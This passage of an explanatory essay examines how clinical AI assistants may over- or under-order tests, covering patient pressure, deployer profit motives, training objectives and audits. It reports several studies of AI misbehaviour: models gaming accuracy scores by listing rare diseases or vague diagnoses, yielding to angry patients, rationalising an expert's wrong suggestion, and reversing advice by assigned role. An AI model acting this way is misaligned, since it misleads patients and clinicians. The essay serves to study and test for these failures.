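The testing threshold helps distinguish respecting a patient's wishes from giving in to pressure. An assistant respects a patient's wishes when it changes its advice because the patient has told it something that affects the threshold or the probability of disease, such as a new symptom, a strong dislike of surgery or a considered preference for knowing. It gives in when it changes its advice because the patient repeated the request, got angry or mentioned that a friend had the scan.

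In the first section's example, the test was right for a patient with a 1% chance of disease because the patient dreaded missing it, and wrong for a man with a 3% chance because he dreaded surgery. An assistant is right to change its advice when either of them explains this.

A patient's values matter most when the decision is close. If only one headache in 10,000 comes from a tumour, a scan is worthwhile only if the patient values finding the tumour at nearly 17,000 units, compared with 100 in the base case. Reassurance could still justify a scan, but only if a normal result would calm her.

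The American Medical Association gives similar advice on requests for advertised drugs. According to The Hospitalist's *Does DTC advertising affect physician prescribing habits?*, the association encourages doctors to talk with the patient but prescribe the drug only if it is indicated and cost-effective.

### A test that can tell the difference

A tester can keep the clinical facts the same and change only what the patient says after the assistant's first answer. For the patient with a 1% chance of disease, the results for two assistants might look like this (the figures are invented):

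| What the patient says next | Assistant A recommends the scan | Assistant B recommends the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Asks a neutral question | 10% | 10% |
| Angrily repeats the request | 45% | 12% |
| Calmly says she understands the risk of needless treatment but would much rather accept it than miss a disease | 50% | 60% |

Assistant A appears to respect the patient's values, but it responds almost as strongly to anger. Assistant B responds mainly to the reason. The test needs the neutral question because advice can drift during a conversation even without pressure.

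The tester should then give the same reason in an angry message, and in the patient's first message instead of her fifth. If the assistant accepts the reason only when she is angry or has asked five times, it is responding to the pressure. Asking the assistant why it changed its answer is less reliable. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (Christophe, Abdul and colleagues, 2026) found that models often used their written reasoning to justify an expert's wrong suggestion.

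The same reasons should also appear in cases far from the threshold, where they should make no difference, and in cases where the patient refuses care. Few real conditions have well-measured thresholds, so a panel of clinicians would have to decide in advance which reasons should change the advice in each case. Finding out what a real patient values is a separate design problem.

Conditional advice should be scored as its own category. Telling the sinus patient "if you're no better in two days, we'll start antibiotics" follows the guideline, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no outcome can count conditional agreement as giving in.

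Ping and colleagues found that how often models gave in varied more between medical questions than between models, so a ranking of models based on three scenarios could change with three others.

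## Checking what the deploying organisation earns from more care

Patients and doctors can pressure an assistant during a conversation, but its deployer influences it beforehand by choosing its instructions, its sources and the services it can offer. Many deployers earn more when patients get more care. Most recent news stories about AI raising health costs concern billing, and bills can rise without patients getting more care, so these stories don't necessarily show that this incentive leads to overuse.

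Suppose three clinics install AI systems and each starts to collect $60 more per visit. At the first, the software writes a fuller note of the same ten-minute conversation, so the clinic bills for a more complex visit. At the second, an assistant reminds doctors to order kidney tests that their diabetic patients need but often miss. At the third, an assistant adds a blood panel for a man with a sore shoulder. An insurer that looked only at total spending would see the same increase at all three. But the fuller note involved no extra care, the kidney tests corrected underuse, and only the blood panel was low-value care.

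### The $942 million dispute

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) represents companies that insure about a third of Americans. In September 2026 it estimated that hospitals' AI coding tools had cost those companies $942 million over two years. According to Muoio (2026), in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, hospitals were classifying more inpatient stays as medically complex. Hyde (2026), in *Hospitals Using AI to Push Medical Costs Higher by $942 Million*, attributes about $650 million of this to secondary diagnoses (conditions other than the main reason for the stay) that moved claims into a better-paid category.

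The association compared hospitals with similar patients and found that treatment had not risen along with the diagnoses. For example, some hospitals diagnosed much more anaemia without giving correspondingly more blood transfusions. Razia Hashmi, a BCBSA vice president, conceded to reporters that some of the change could be correct coding, but thought it more likely that hospitals were using the technology to inflate their bills.

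The comparison with treatment is weaker than it looks. In an earlier BCBSA study from March, transfusions did not rise significantly at the hospitals where diagnoses of anaemia after childbirth rose most, according to Digital Health Insights. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* objects that the study assumed a woman with this diagnosis should get a transfusion. Doctors usually treat milder cases with iron and keep transfusions for severe ones. The lack of a significant rise could therefore mean that hospitals exaggerated, or that they began to record real but mild anaemia that previously went unrecorded. Digital Health Insights also cautions that the March research suggests a link between AI and higher costs but is not definitive.

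In July, the American Hospital Association had already called such accusations unsubstantiated in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) and accused insurers of using them as a pretext for paying hospitals less. Vendors say their tools correct years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

Insurers are an interested party, because they save money when they reclassify a complex stay as a simple one. They also have a reason to exaggerate illness, since Medicare pays private insurers more for sicker members. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI Enabled Scribing* cites a Senate staff report with many examples of software used to "manufacture" diagnoses for this purpose.

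Even if BCBSA's estimate is accurate, it is evidence of coding intensity, not overtesting. Its central finding, that treatment did not rise with the diagnoses, is if anything slight evidence against overtreatment at those hospitals.

### What a scribe adds to the bill

The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US organisation that evaluates health technology, published a broader warning in October 2026. According to Owens (2026), in *AI's rocky road in health care*, PHTI argues that the AI tools that fit best with payment per service have spread fastest. These are mostly administrative tools, such as AI scribes, which listen to visits and write the doctor's notes.

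Pennic (2026), in *PHTI Releases Landmark Framework to Scale High-Value Clinical AI Over Administrative Waste*, reports that a scribe led to 5% more visits billed at level 5, the most complex, and 7% more at level 4 among established patients. The scribe brought in an average of $1,004 more per doctor each month, but that figure comes from a single health system, McLeod Health, in an assessment of the scribe vendor Suki, according to HIT Consultant.

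A study at the University of California, San Francisco, found a gain about a quarter as large, $3,044 per doctor per year. According to Awesome Capital's (2026) summary, doctors with a scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units a week (Medicare's measure of how much work a service takes) and saw about 0.8 more patients. The researchers could not tell how much of the gain came from fuller coding and how much from extra services, but an ordinary follow-up visit is worth at least 1.3 units, so the extra visits could explain more than half of the gain. Those visits may well have gone to people who had been waiting for an appointment.

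Trilliant Health found a shift toward higher-paid visit codes at all six health systems it examined, according to HLTH (2026). PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) notes that complex visits were already becoming more common before scribes arrived, partly because patients were getting older. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore exaggerate the scribes' effect. Some insurers now pay unusual level 4 and 5 bills at one level lower, about $50 less per visit, according to Advisory Board (2026). These disputes are about the price of a visit, and the patient may get the same care regardless of the outcome.

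Coding could still lead to overtesting indirectly. If a scribe adds "anaemia" to a man's record because it pays better, a clinical assistant that reads the record next year may accept the diagnosis and recommend a colonoscopy to look for a source of bleeding. None of these studies looked for this effect, but a tester could give an assistant the same record with and without the extra codes and compare its orders.

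### The alert that a drug maker bought

The clearest precedent for bought clinical advice comes from Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that gave doctors free software for keeping patient records and earned money from advertising and deals with drug companies. In 2016 it agreed to build an alert about pain for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, in return for nearly $1 million.

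The alert looked like ordinary medical guidance. It prompted the doctor to record the patient's pain level, then listed options ranging from a referral to a pain specialist to an opioid prescription. Purdue wanted more prescriptions for extended-release opioids, which act for many hours. In March 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had advised doctors to start with immediate-release opioids if they used opioids for chronic pain at all. The alert went live that July and appeared about 230 million times before it stopped in spring 2019.

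In a settlement that US prosecutors announced in January 2020, Practice Fusion admitted taking the money and agreed to pay $145 million. According to the prosecutors, it had promoted the alert to Purdue as a good investment because doctors would prescribe more. It had also let drug companies help choose the guidelines behind such alerts, decide which patients would trigger them and, in some cases, write the text. Later that year, Purdue pleaded guilty to federal charges that covered its payments to Practice Fusion.

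Prosecutors also said that doctors who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. This suggests the alert had an effect, but doctors with many pain patients would have triggered it more often and might have prescribed more opioids anyway. It is hard to say how many of the prescriptions resulted from Purdue's payment.

A doctor might reasonably have chosen any option on the list for some patient. The bias came from which options Practice Fusion included and when it showed them. A sponsor could influence a clinical assistant in the same way, by choosing the documents it searches or the treatments it mentions first. This influence would be harder to detect, because an alert has fixed text that an investigator can read, while an assistant writes a new answer each time.

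### Who profits from the advice today

Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*, reports that OpenEvidence, one of the most popular assistants among US doctors, also began as a free product that earned money from advertising, as did the original products of its competitor Doximity. Both companies now sell to hospitals as well. Advertising gives them a motive to favour advertisers, but an advertisement beside an answer is very different from a payment to change the answer, and Palmer reports no evidence that advertisers influence what either assistant recommends.

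In the July 2026 update to NOHARM, the safety benchmark based on specialist consultations, OpenEvidence, Doximity and two other clinical assistants made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. But the benchmark doesn't measure whether an assistant favours an advertiser's drug over an equally safe competitor. Researchers could test this by recording how often an assistant names each drug before and after its manufacturer starts to advertise, and comparing the change with that for drugs whose advertising stayed the same.

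Some consumer assistants belong to companies that sell tests. In 2025 Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring, began selling US customers a $99 panel of 50 blood markers, and its AI adviser helps explain the results. Function Health, which sells memberships that include more than 100 laboratory tests, bought the body-scanning company Ezra the same year. With that many tests, most healthy people would have at least one abnormal result by chance. An adviser that recommended a repeat test or a scan for each abnormal result would be good for sales. Again, this shows only a motive. The companies could also use their advisers to reassure customers about slightly abnormal results, which would benefit those who have already paid for the panel.

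Part of the sales argument for AI that reads scans is the revenue from the care that follows. In 2024 Bharadwaj and colleagues published a calculator for hospitals considering a radiology AI platform. It estimated a five-year return of 451%, which included revenue from follow-up scans, admissions and procedures. They described this follow-up as clinically beneficial, and some of it surely would be, since a missed clot or tumour can kill. But the hospital would earn the same revenue if half the follow-up were useless. The 451% is a projection, so it can't show that hospitals with the software overtreat patients.

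Dental software comes closer to showing an effect. Overjet, Pearl and VideaHealth sell programs that mark possible decay on X-rays, and all three have advertised that patients accept more of the recommended treatment when they can see the marked image. If that is true, the software increases treatment. It could be persuading sceptical patients to accept fillings they need, or helping dentists sell unnecessary ones. Acceptance rates can't distinguish these, and in the Swiss study 28% of dentists recommended unnecessary treatment without any software. Overjet also sells to dental insurers, which use it to review claims. Running the same X-rays through the versions for dentists and insurers would show whether they mark the same teeth.

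### Adding the deployer's margin to the threshold

The threshold formula can include these motives. Let R be what the deployer gains from each test, in the same units as the harm to the patient. From the deployer's point of view, the harm of the test falls from T to T − R, and the testing threshold becomes:

p > ((1 − Sp)·H + T − R) / ((1 − Sp)·H + Se·B)

With the base numbers and R = 1, the deployer's threshold for testing is 0.5/91, or about 0.5%, compared with the patient's own threshold of 1.6%. If R reached 1.5, the deployer's threshold would be zero and it would do best by testing everyone.

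R depends on both the deployer's profit in dollars and how willing it is to trade the patient's welfare for money, as in the models of physicians' behaviour. A clinic that refuses to make that trade has an R of zero, however profitable its scanner is.

Testing 1,000 people with a 1% chance of disease leaves them 590 units worse off in total but earns the deployer 1,000 units, so the deployer's own tally favours testing by 410 units. At a 5% chance of disease the patients benefit from the test anyway, and at 0.1% even this deployer would advise against it. A margin of this size changes the advice for two groups. People with a chance of disease between about 0.5% and 1.6% get a test they should not have, and people between about 45% and 50% get a test when they should go straight to treatment.

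A deployer may instead earn most of its money from treatment, as a dental practice does. If it gains five units from each treatment, treating a healthy person seems to cost only five units instead of ten, and treating a sick one seems to gain 105. Liability and payment for doing less also fit into the formula:

| What the deployer counts | Test above | Treat without testing above |
|---|---|---|
| Only the patient's welfare | 1.6% | 45% |
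| Also a gain of 1 unit per test | 0.5% | 50% |
| Also a gain of 5 units per treatment | 1.1% | 27% |
| Also a loss of 1 unit per test | 2.7% | 39% |
| Also 100 units of blame for each missed case | 0.8% | 29% |

Profit on treatment lowers both the threshold for testing and the threshold for treating without a test. As a result, more people who are probably healthy are tested, and people with a 30% or 40% chance of disease are treated without the test they should have had first. An auditor who counted only tests could miss this second kind of overuse.

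### Deployers who earn by doing less

A medical group that receives a fixed sum per patient loses money on each test, so its R is negative. At R = −1, the threshold rises to 2.7%. Testing 1,000 people who each have a 2% chance of disease would leave them 320 units better off, but this deployer would advise against it. The group has some reason to look further ahead, since it may have to pay for the disease later if the patient stays, but that reason is weaker if she is likely to change insurer next year.

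Medicare's WISeR model began in January 2026 in six states. Its contractors use AI to help review requests for a small number of services, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis, before Medicare agrees to pay. They receive a share of what Medicare saves when care doesn't go ahead. Many of the services are good targets. Trials have found, for example, that arthroscopy does little for an arthritic knee. A human clinician must approve each refusal, and Medicare adjusts the payments for quality. But a contractor still gains from a wrong refusal unless Medicare catches it under the quality rules. The payment terms give contractors a motive to refuse too much care, but they aren't evidence that contractors do so.

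Appeals give some indication of how often insurers refuse care that they should cover. PHTI cites figures for Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, in which patients or doctors appeal 12% of refusals and win 82% of those appeals, so about 10% of all refusals are reversed. Nobody knows how many of the 88% of refusals that aren't appealed were wrong. The 82% can't be applied to them, because people presumably appeal the refusals they expect to overturn.

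Insurers' rules can also reach doctors as advice. Optum, part of UnitedHealth, and the insurer Highmark are developing systems that compare an order with the insurer's policy during the visit. In PHTI's illustration, a doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy, and the system shows that the guideline supports 12, which the insurer can approve at once. A busy doctor might well settle for 12, even for the unusual patient who needs 18. Optum says that a related product for prescriptions cut appeals by 88% and refusals over missing information by 68% in a trial run at Cleveland Clinic. Appeals may have fallen because more requests were right the first time or because doctors stopped asking for things, and an insurer would save money either way.

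### Fear of blame

Liability can also influence an assistant. A patient may sue over a missed tumour but will rarely sue over an unnecessary blood panel. If a deployer counts each missed case as 100 units of harm to itself, on top of the harm to the patient, its testing threshold falls to 0.8%. The patient who dreads missed disease has the same threshold, but here it reflects the company's fear of liability, and the assistant applies it to every patient.

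Doctors who use the assistant have their own legal worries. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, analyse a doctor who gets a recommendation from an AI system that gives no reasons. If she follows it and it is wrong, she bears only a share, s, of the liability, because the manufacturer may bear the rest. If she rejects it and it was right, she bears all of it. Let a be the chance that the recommendation is right. Following it exposes her to (1 − a)·s and rejecting it to a, so a doctor who cared only about liability would follow it whenever:

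a > s / (1 + s)

If she would bear half the blame, she should follow any system that is right more than a third of the time. The analysis leaves out what she learned from examining the patient, which ought to count for a great deal. But when the assistant suggests a test, the pressure to follow it may be even stronger than the formula implies. She is so unlikely to be sued over a needless test that s is close to zero, in which case she should order whatever the assistant suggests.

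An assistant could also reduce defensive testing. Wei and colleagues note that a doctor who agreed with the system could cite that agreement to show that she was not negligent. If an assistant advises against an early back scan and gives good reasons, its advice might protect a doctor who would otherwise have ordered the scan for fear of being sued. US patients who could not sue had 22% less diagnostic testing, so there may be a lot of defensive testing to prevent. Any reduction would depend on courts accepting the assistant's advice as evidence of reasonable care, and on the assistant not being biased toward defensive testing itself.

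### Same cases, different instructions

A tester can find out whether a deployer's interests affect its assistant by giving the same model the same cases, once with neutral instructions and once with each deployer's exact instructions. Instructions can change what a model orders. In the *NEJM AI* study, telling models to save money made their plans cheaper. An instruction like "Be thorough and mention any of our services that may help" could have the opposite effect, even without explicitly telling the model to sell more tests.

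Here are invented results for a company that sells blood panels but not scans, and for a capitated group that pays for both:

| Instructions | Needless panels ordered | Needed panels ordered | Needless scans ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 90% | 12% |
| Panel seller | 45% | 93% | 14% |
| Capitated group | 9% | 71% | 6% |

With the seller's instructions, the model orders 25 more panels per 100 cases that don't need one, but only three more per 100 cases that do. The number of scans hardly changes. If the instructions had simply made the model more cautious, scans should have risen too, so the pattern suggests a push toward what the company sells. With the capitated group's instructions, the model orders 11 fewer needless panels per 100, but it also misses 19 more of the needed ones. Measuring only needless care would make the capitated group's assistant look best.

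Most of the cases should be close calls, because a modest margin changes the advice only near one of the two thresholds. On obvious cases alone, a biased assistant and an unbiased one could get the same score. The test also has to be fairly large. Reliably detecting a rise in needless orders from 10% to 15% would take nearly 700 cases per set of instructions if each set were tested on different cases, and usually fewer if both were tested on the same ones.

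The instructions are only one way a deployer can influence the advice. It may also have trained the model further, limited the documents the model searches, or built a menu that lists only its own services. The tester should therefore run both the finished product and the bare model given the deployer's instructions. If their advice differs, the tester can change one part of the product at a time, for instance by replacing the company's document library with a neutral one.

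Outsiders can run part of this test without the deployer's help. Clinical AI companies typically don't give researchers automated access, according to Palmer, and a team at NYU Langone Health had to type every question into the products by hand. An outsider can compare several companies' assistants this way, but the assistants may use different models, so a difference in their orders may not come from what the companies earn. Only someone with access to the model and its instructions can hold everything else constant, so a hospital has good reason to ask for access to both before it signs a contract.

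## Writing patient welfare into an assistant's objective

A developer who removes a deployer's sales pitch from an assistant's instructions still has to decide what the assistant should aim for. The same choice comes up in training, where a score defines good advice. Most obvious targets reward bad advice for some patients.

### Six targets and one sore back

The 45-year-old woman with ten days of back pain and no red flags is worried and would like a scan. We assume her chance of serious spinal disease is 0.5% and use the first section's base numbers for everything else.

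| Target | Advice for her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Match physicians | Scan, if most doctors in the records ordered one | Copies bad habits along with good ones |
| Follow guidelines | No scan | Leaves out what she values, and doesn't cover every patient |
| Maximise diagnostic accuracy | Keep testing until the cause is certain | Ignores the harm of tests and treatment |
| Minimise cost | No scan | Also refuses a man with a history of cancer and a weakening leg |
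| Maximise patient satisfaction | Scan | Rewards whatever she already wanted |
| Maximise expected patient welfare | Wait, with a date for review | Needs estimates that are often poor |

Some developers do train models to match physicians. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) rewards a model for recommending the examinations found in real patients' records. *MedAction* avoids this kind of reward by design. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) takes models through real emergency visits for chest pain, charges for each request, and counts how often they ask for a test the treating team never performed. As with *CAREAgent*'s extra orders, the record can't show which of those requests were needless.

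Diagnostic accuracy can lead to too much testing or too little, although it sounds like a safer objective. A positive scan would raise the woman's chance of serious disease from 0.5% to about 4%, so "no serious disease" would still be the best guess. Only a further test, such as a biopsy, could improve on that guess. An accuracy score has no penalty for either test, so it favors doing both. For a patient who starts at 5%, a positive scan raises the chance to 32%. The best guess is still "no serious disease", so the scan doesn't improve the accuracy score, even though treatment is worthwhile above 9%.

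Models can also exploit an accuracy score. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that listed rare diseases in every case to earn points, and others that gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases. A doctor who took such a list seriously could find a reason to order another test for each diagnosis on it.

Another problem with satisfaction is that the user may not be the patient. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) studies assistants that advise the caregivers of sick children. One remedy it tests is adding an instruction that the patient is "the primary beneficiary of your recommendations".

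### A specification someone can check

"Do what is best for the patient" is too vague to train or audit. A workable version would require the assistant to do six things, shown here for the woman with back pain:

1. Estimate the probability of disease before any test, and say where the estimate comes from. Hers is 0.5%.
2. List what each result would change. A negative scan would change nothing. A positive one would leave her at about 4%, still below the 9% at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so neither result should change her treatment.
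3. Count the harm of the test and of the cascade it may start. With the first section's invented figures for irrelevant findings, that comes to 2.5 units.
4. Explain what a scan can and can't show, then ask her what matters to her.
5. Offer watchful waiting by name, with a date for review and a list of symptoms that should bring her back at once.
6. Give its reasons and its numbers, so that she or her doctor can correct them.

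Waiting must be an option because it can be better than both scanning and not scanning. Suppose 1,000 women like her wait six weeks, by which time 900 have recovered and the other 100 include all five who have serious disease. Suppose also that the delay lowers the benefit of treating a sick woman from 100 units to 90.

| Plan for 1,000 women | Total effect on them, in units |
|---|---|
| Scan everyone now and treat the positives | −3,045 |
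| Never scan | 0 |
| Wait six weeks, then scan the 100 still in pain | +60 |

An assistant that could only answer yes or no to a scan would miss the best plan, which is to wait. But waiting would lose its advantage if one of the five sick women felt better for a while and stayed at home. It would then score −22, slightly worse than never scanning. The review date and the list of symptoms are meant to prevent this.

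Asking patients what matters to them is harder than it sounds. *What Is Clinical Medicine* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes two approaches proposed by Emanuel and Emanuel. In the interpretive model, the doctor draws out the patient's values and helps her choose care that fits them. In the deliberative model, they also discuss which health-related values are worth pursuing. A patient who has never heard of overdiagnosis probably needs some of that discussion, but an assistant that conducts it badly could talk her into the deployer's preferences.

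*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) reviews formal methods for turning values into numbers. In one, the standard gamble, a person chooses between living in poorer health for certain and a gamble that leads to either normal health or death. The interviewer changes the odds until the person has no preference. Few patients with back pain would be willing to complete such an interview. A shorter method is to ask a patient how many people she would accept being treated needlessly for each serious disease found. If she says ten, B is ten times H, as in the base numbers. Yu and colleagues warn that such answers depend on how the question is framed, so the assistant should ask in more than one way and check that the answers agree.

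### Whose costs count

A patient's welfare includes what she pays for her own care. If a scan would cost her $600 and she would have to skip other care to pay for it, that cost is a harm of the test, and she can say how much it matters to her. Her insurer's payment is a separate issue because she bears almost none of it.

Whether to count costs to society is a harder question, and doctors have argued about it for decades. In 1984 the physician Norman Levinsky argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that doctors must do everything they believe may benefit each patient, regardless of cost. On this view, a patient can't trust an adviser who secretly weighs her care against someone else's. The physician Peter Ubel argued in *Pricing Life* (2000) that doctors should sometimes withhold care whose small benefit doesn't justify its cost, because resources are limited and rules made far from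 the bedside can't fit every case.

Suppose a clinic has one free scan this week. With the base numbers, a patient with a 2% chance of disease would gain 0.32 units from it, and one with a 5% chance would gain 3.05. An assistant that considered only the first patient would book the slot for her. This example supports Ubel's side, but the clinic can solve the problem with an open rule that gives scans to the highest-risk patients first, without having an assistant tell the first patient that a scan would do her no good.

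Unlike a doctor at the bedside, an assistant could also ration care for millions of people through one hidden setting. Money saved by a private insurer doesn't necessarily pay for anyone else's treatment. The safer design leaves the insurer's and society's costs out of the patient-welfare score and shows them separately. If a health service has decided not to pay for a test, the assistant should say so and name the rule. This dispute doesn't affect the case of the woman with back pain, since the scan would be bad for her even if it were free.

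### Whether models act on the values they are given

Specifying whose welfare counts doesn't ensure that a model will act in that person's interest. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a short 14-year-old boy with borderline growth hormone levels and told it to answer as his doctor, his insurer or his parents. As the doctor it recommended hormone treatment, and as the insurer it gave a scientific rationale for refusing it, according to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025). This is one case and an old model, but it shows that an assigned role can reverse the advice given about the same patient.

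An assistant's recommendations can also depend on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found this in 35,055 answers from 41 models about 19 mental health cases, each described by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Many models gave clinicians something like a specialist's consultation and gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice.

Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, also tested whether examples could teach a model his priorities. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), he decided which patient in each of 200 simulated pairs should be seen first, then gave the pairs to three models. He prompted them to consider how much each patient would benefit from being seen a day earlier, which is close to a patient-welfare objective. Harvard Magazine reports that agreement with Kohane dropped in the harder cases. Sample decisions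 made GPT-4 agree with him more often, but made Claude less consistent and less likely to agree. Developers therefore can't assume that good examples will help. Kohane's own choices were the study's only reference standard.

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested what happens when patients state their values. He gave four models a cancer case and a chest discomfort case, each with either one of 12 patient statements, such as a preference for quality of life over length of life, or no stated preference. In each of the 104 answers, the model rated how aggressive its own recommendation was on a scale from 1 to 5.

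All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift (the paper's text also gives 3% to 7%, which doesn't match its own figures). A small shift can be appropriate when a decision is clear-cut, since values matter most in close decisions, but Basu's experiment didn't separate the two. The experiment does show that an acknowledgment such as "I understand you want to avoid side effects" is no evidence that the advice has changed.

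Basu also tried different instructions on GPT-5.2 with one of the cases. Making it list the patient's values first reduced the average shift from 17% of the maximum to 15%, while making it score each treatment against those values raised it to 23%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they give some reason to put the patient's answer into the calculation instead of only requiring the assistant to mention it.

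A model has priorities even when nobody states any. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) inferred these priorities from models' choices in 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a doctor must choose between holding a psychiatric patient against his will and discharging him. Physicians checked which options promoted or violated each of four values: respect for the patient's wishes (autonomy), acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm, and justice. A regression then found the weights on these values that best explained each model's choices.

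The combined choices of 25 US physicians implied a weight of 44% on autonomy. Eight of the 12 models were no further from this combined profile than most individual physicians were. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a weight of only 6% to 13%. These percentages are uncertain, because only two of the 12 models kept the same ranking of the four values when other physicians relabelled the cases. However, mostly the same models remained furthest from the physicians.

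The physicians' disagreement also makes it hard to design an assistant that matches them. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, neither option got more than 70% of their votes. Yet on 82% of the dilemmas, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in ten. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can see another doctor, but a hospital that uses only one assistant applies the same priorities to every patient.

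Goldberg and colleagues proposed in *NEJM AI* in 2026 that clinical AI should carry a "Values In the Model" label, somewhat like a nutrition label. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* summarises the plan. Testers would run each system on a library of cases in which values conflict, then report whether it leans toward aggressive or conservative care and whose choices its recommendations resemble, such as patients' or insurers'. The label would also disclose whether developers had trained the system to recommend more interventions, and would separate choices about money from choices for the individual patient.

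One label per model would be too crude because a model's rating can differ between cases. In Basu's test, GPT-5.2 rated its default advice at 4 for the heart case and 3 for the cancer case. A role in the instructions can also reverse a model's advice, so the label has to describe the finished product and be renewed when the deployer changes that product.

### Putting a price on each test

Some systems build the trade-off into how they choose tests. ACTMED, developed by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, estimates how informative each test would be by having a language model simulate plausible results. On datasets totaling about 1,000 patients, its stopping rule cut the number of tests by nearly half, with accuracy at least as good as that of simpler methods. Three clinicians and two senior medical students judged 94.5% of its decisions reasonable.

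But an informative test may still not help the patient. The first section's patient at 60%, for example, should go straight to treatment. The experiments also assign every test the same cost. A developer could keep the simulated results but score them by B, H and T instead of by information.

Other developers let a model learn by trial and error. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues rewarded a model for correctly diagnosing four abdominal diseases while taking the cost of tests into account, and training reduced that cost. They also trained it to state its confidence accurately, with a reward that was highest for confident correct answers and lowest for confident wrong ones. A welfare calculation needs this kind of training because comparing a probability with a threshold is useless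 if the probability is wrong.

Most of these prices are in money. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the paper on Microsoft's diagnostic tool, uses price to discourage indiscriminate testing and to represent other burdens. Price represents those burdens poorly when a cheap blood panel leads to a cascade of follow-up care. *EvoClinician* (2026) keeps its costs in a table that others can replace as long as they report the new one. A replacement table could use units of harm to the patient instead of money.

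### How a penalty on tests turns into missed care

Too large a penalty on tests can cause underuse. If a test does half a unit of harm but the score subtracts five, the testing threshold rises from 1.6% to 6.6%. Patients with a 5% chance of disease then go untested, although each would gain about three units on average from testing.

Underuse can also occur when the penalty for testing is set correctly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained a small medical model on simulated patients. The model lost 0.03 points for each question about a symptom or test result, and earned points for its final decision according to how well that decision suited the patient's hidden condition. Because Murphy and Saenz had written the simulator, they could calculate the best possible strategy. In one task, deciding how to handle chest or abdominal pain,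 that strategy used about 3.9 questions per patient.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chest or abdominal pain: questions asked | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Average score, all patients | 0.251 | 0.285 |
| Average score, high-risk patients | 0.160 | 0.098 |
| Medication refills: questions asked | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Average score, all patients | 0.318 | 0.431 |
| Average score, high-risk patients | 0.195 | 0.032 |

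In both tasks, the average result improved while high-risk patients did worse. Only two of the 60 test patients in the first task and seven of the 60 in the second were high-risk, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But a drop is plausible because skipping a question saves a little on every patient and seriously harms only a few, so a model can learn to skip questions long before it learns from the harm.

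Murphy and Saenz also tried giving the model credit for questions that reduced uncertainty. In a task about blood-thinner doses, the best strategy was to ask about 2.8 questions. The model asked too few (1.2) with a small credit, close to the best number (2.7) with a medium one, and too many (4.1) with a large one.

A more direct remedy is to subtract points both for each needless test and for each needed test the model leaves out, so that it can't improve its score just by testing less. The training cases must include enough high-risk patients for the penalty on missed tests to matter, and testers should report results for those patients separately.

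Developers also have to publish the weights, because they can decide which assistant looks best. *GPAgentBench-2K* tested models on 201 patients who needed a referral and 284 whom a family doctor could manage. The error rates work out to about 155 missed referrals and 38 needless ones for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 81 missed and 204 needless for Kimi K2.6. Claude does better if both errors count equally, but Kimi does better if a missed referral counts more than about 2.2 times as much as a needless one.

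A developer can also set a separate limit for each kind of error, so that correct diagnoses can't offset missed referrals. When *GPAgentBench-2K* trained a small model this way, it missed 82.1% of needed referrals, compared with 83.6% for a model trained on a single combined score. Needless referrals also fell, from 28.5% to 26.1%. The model still missed far too many needed referrals to be safe.

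### When people disagree about welfare

A sceptic can fairly argue that welfare is too contested to write into software. The boy in Yu and colleagues' example might think two extra centimetres of height are worth two years of daily injections, while his doctor and his insurer might disagree. No formula can combine their interests into one number that all three would accept.

The disagreement remains, however, if the objective leaves welfare unspecified. An assistant that matches physicians inherits whatever values those physicians had, and one that only minimises cost in effect sets the benefit of care to zero. If the weight on welfare is written down, a patient or regulator can at least object to it.

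The disagreement also matters less often than it seems to. An assistant can run the calculation over a range of reasonable values and see whether the advice changes. With the cascade included, the testing threshold is 3.8% for the base patient, 1.9% for the one who dreads missed disease and 6.9% for the one who dreads surgery. The woman with back pain has a 0.5% chance of disease, which is below all three thresholds, so people with quite different values should agree that she can wait. At a 5% chance, the first two patients should have the test and the third should not, so the assistant has to ask about the patient's values before it recommends anything.

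That check won't settle the boy's case, because people disagree about how much height is worth and whose values should decide. The assistant should set out the likely gain in height, the burden of the injections and the insurer's rule, and leave the choice to the boy, his parents and his doctor.

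## Auditing orders once the assistant is in use

An audit has to compare the care patients get with the assistant and without it, because a sound objective and good results on written cases don't show how the assistant changes orders in a clinic. Doctors accept some suggestions and ignore others, and patients arrive with problems that no tester thought of. Few studies of live use have made this comparison for medical tests.

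### What live clinics have shown

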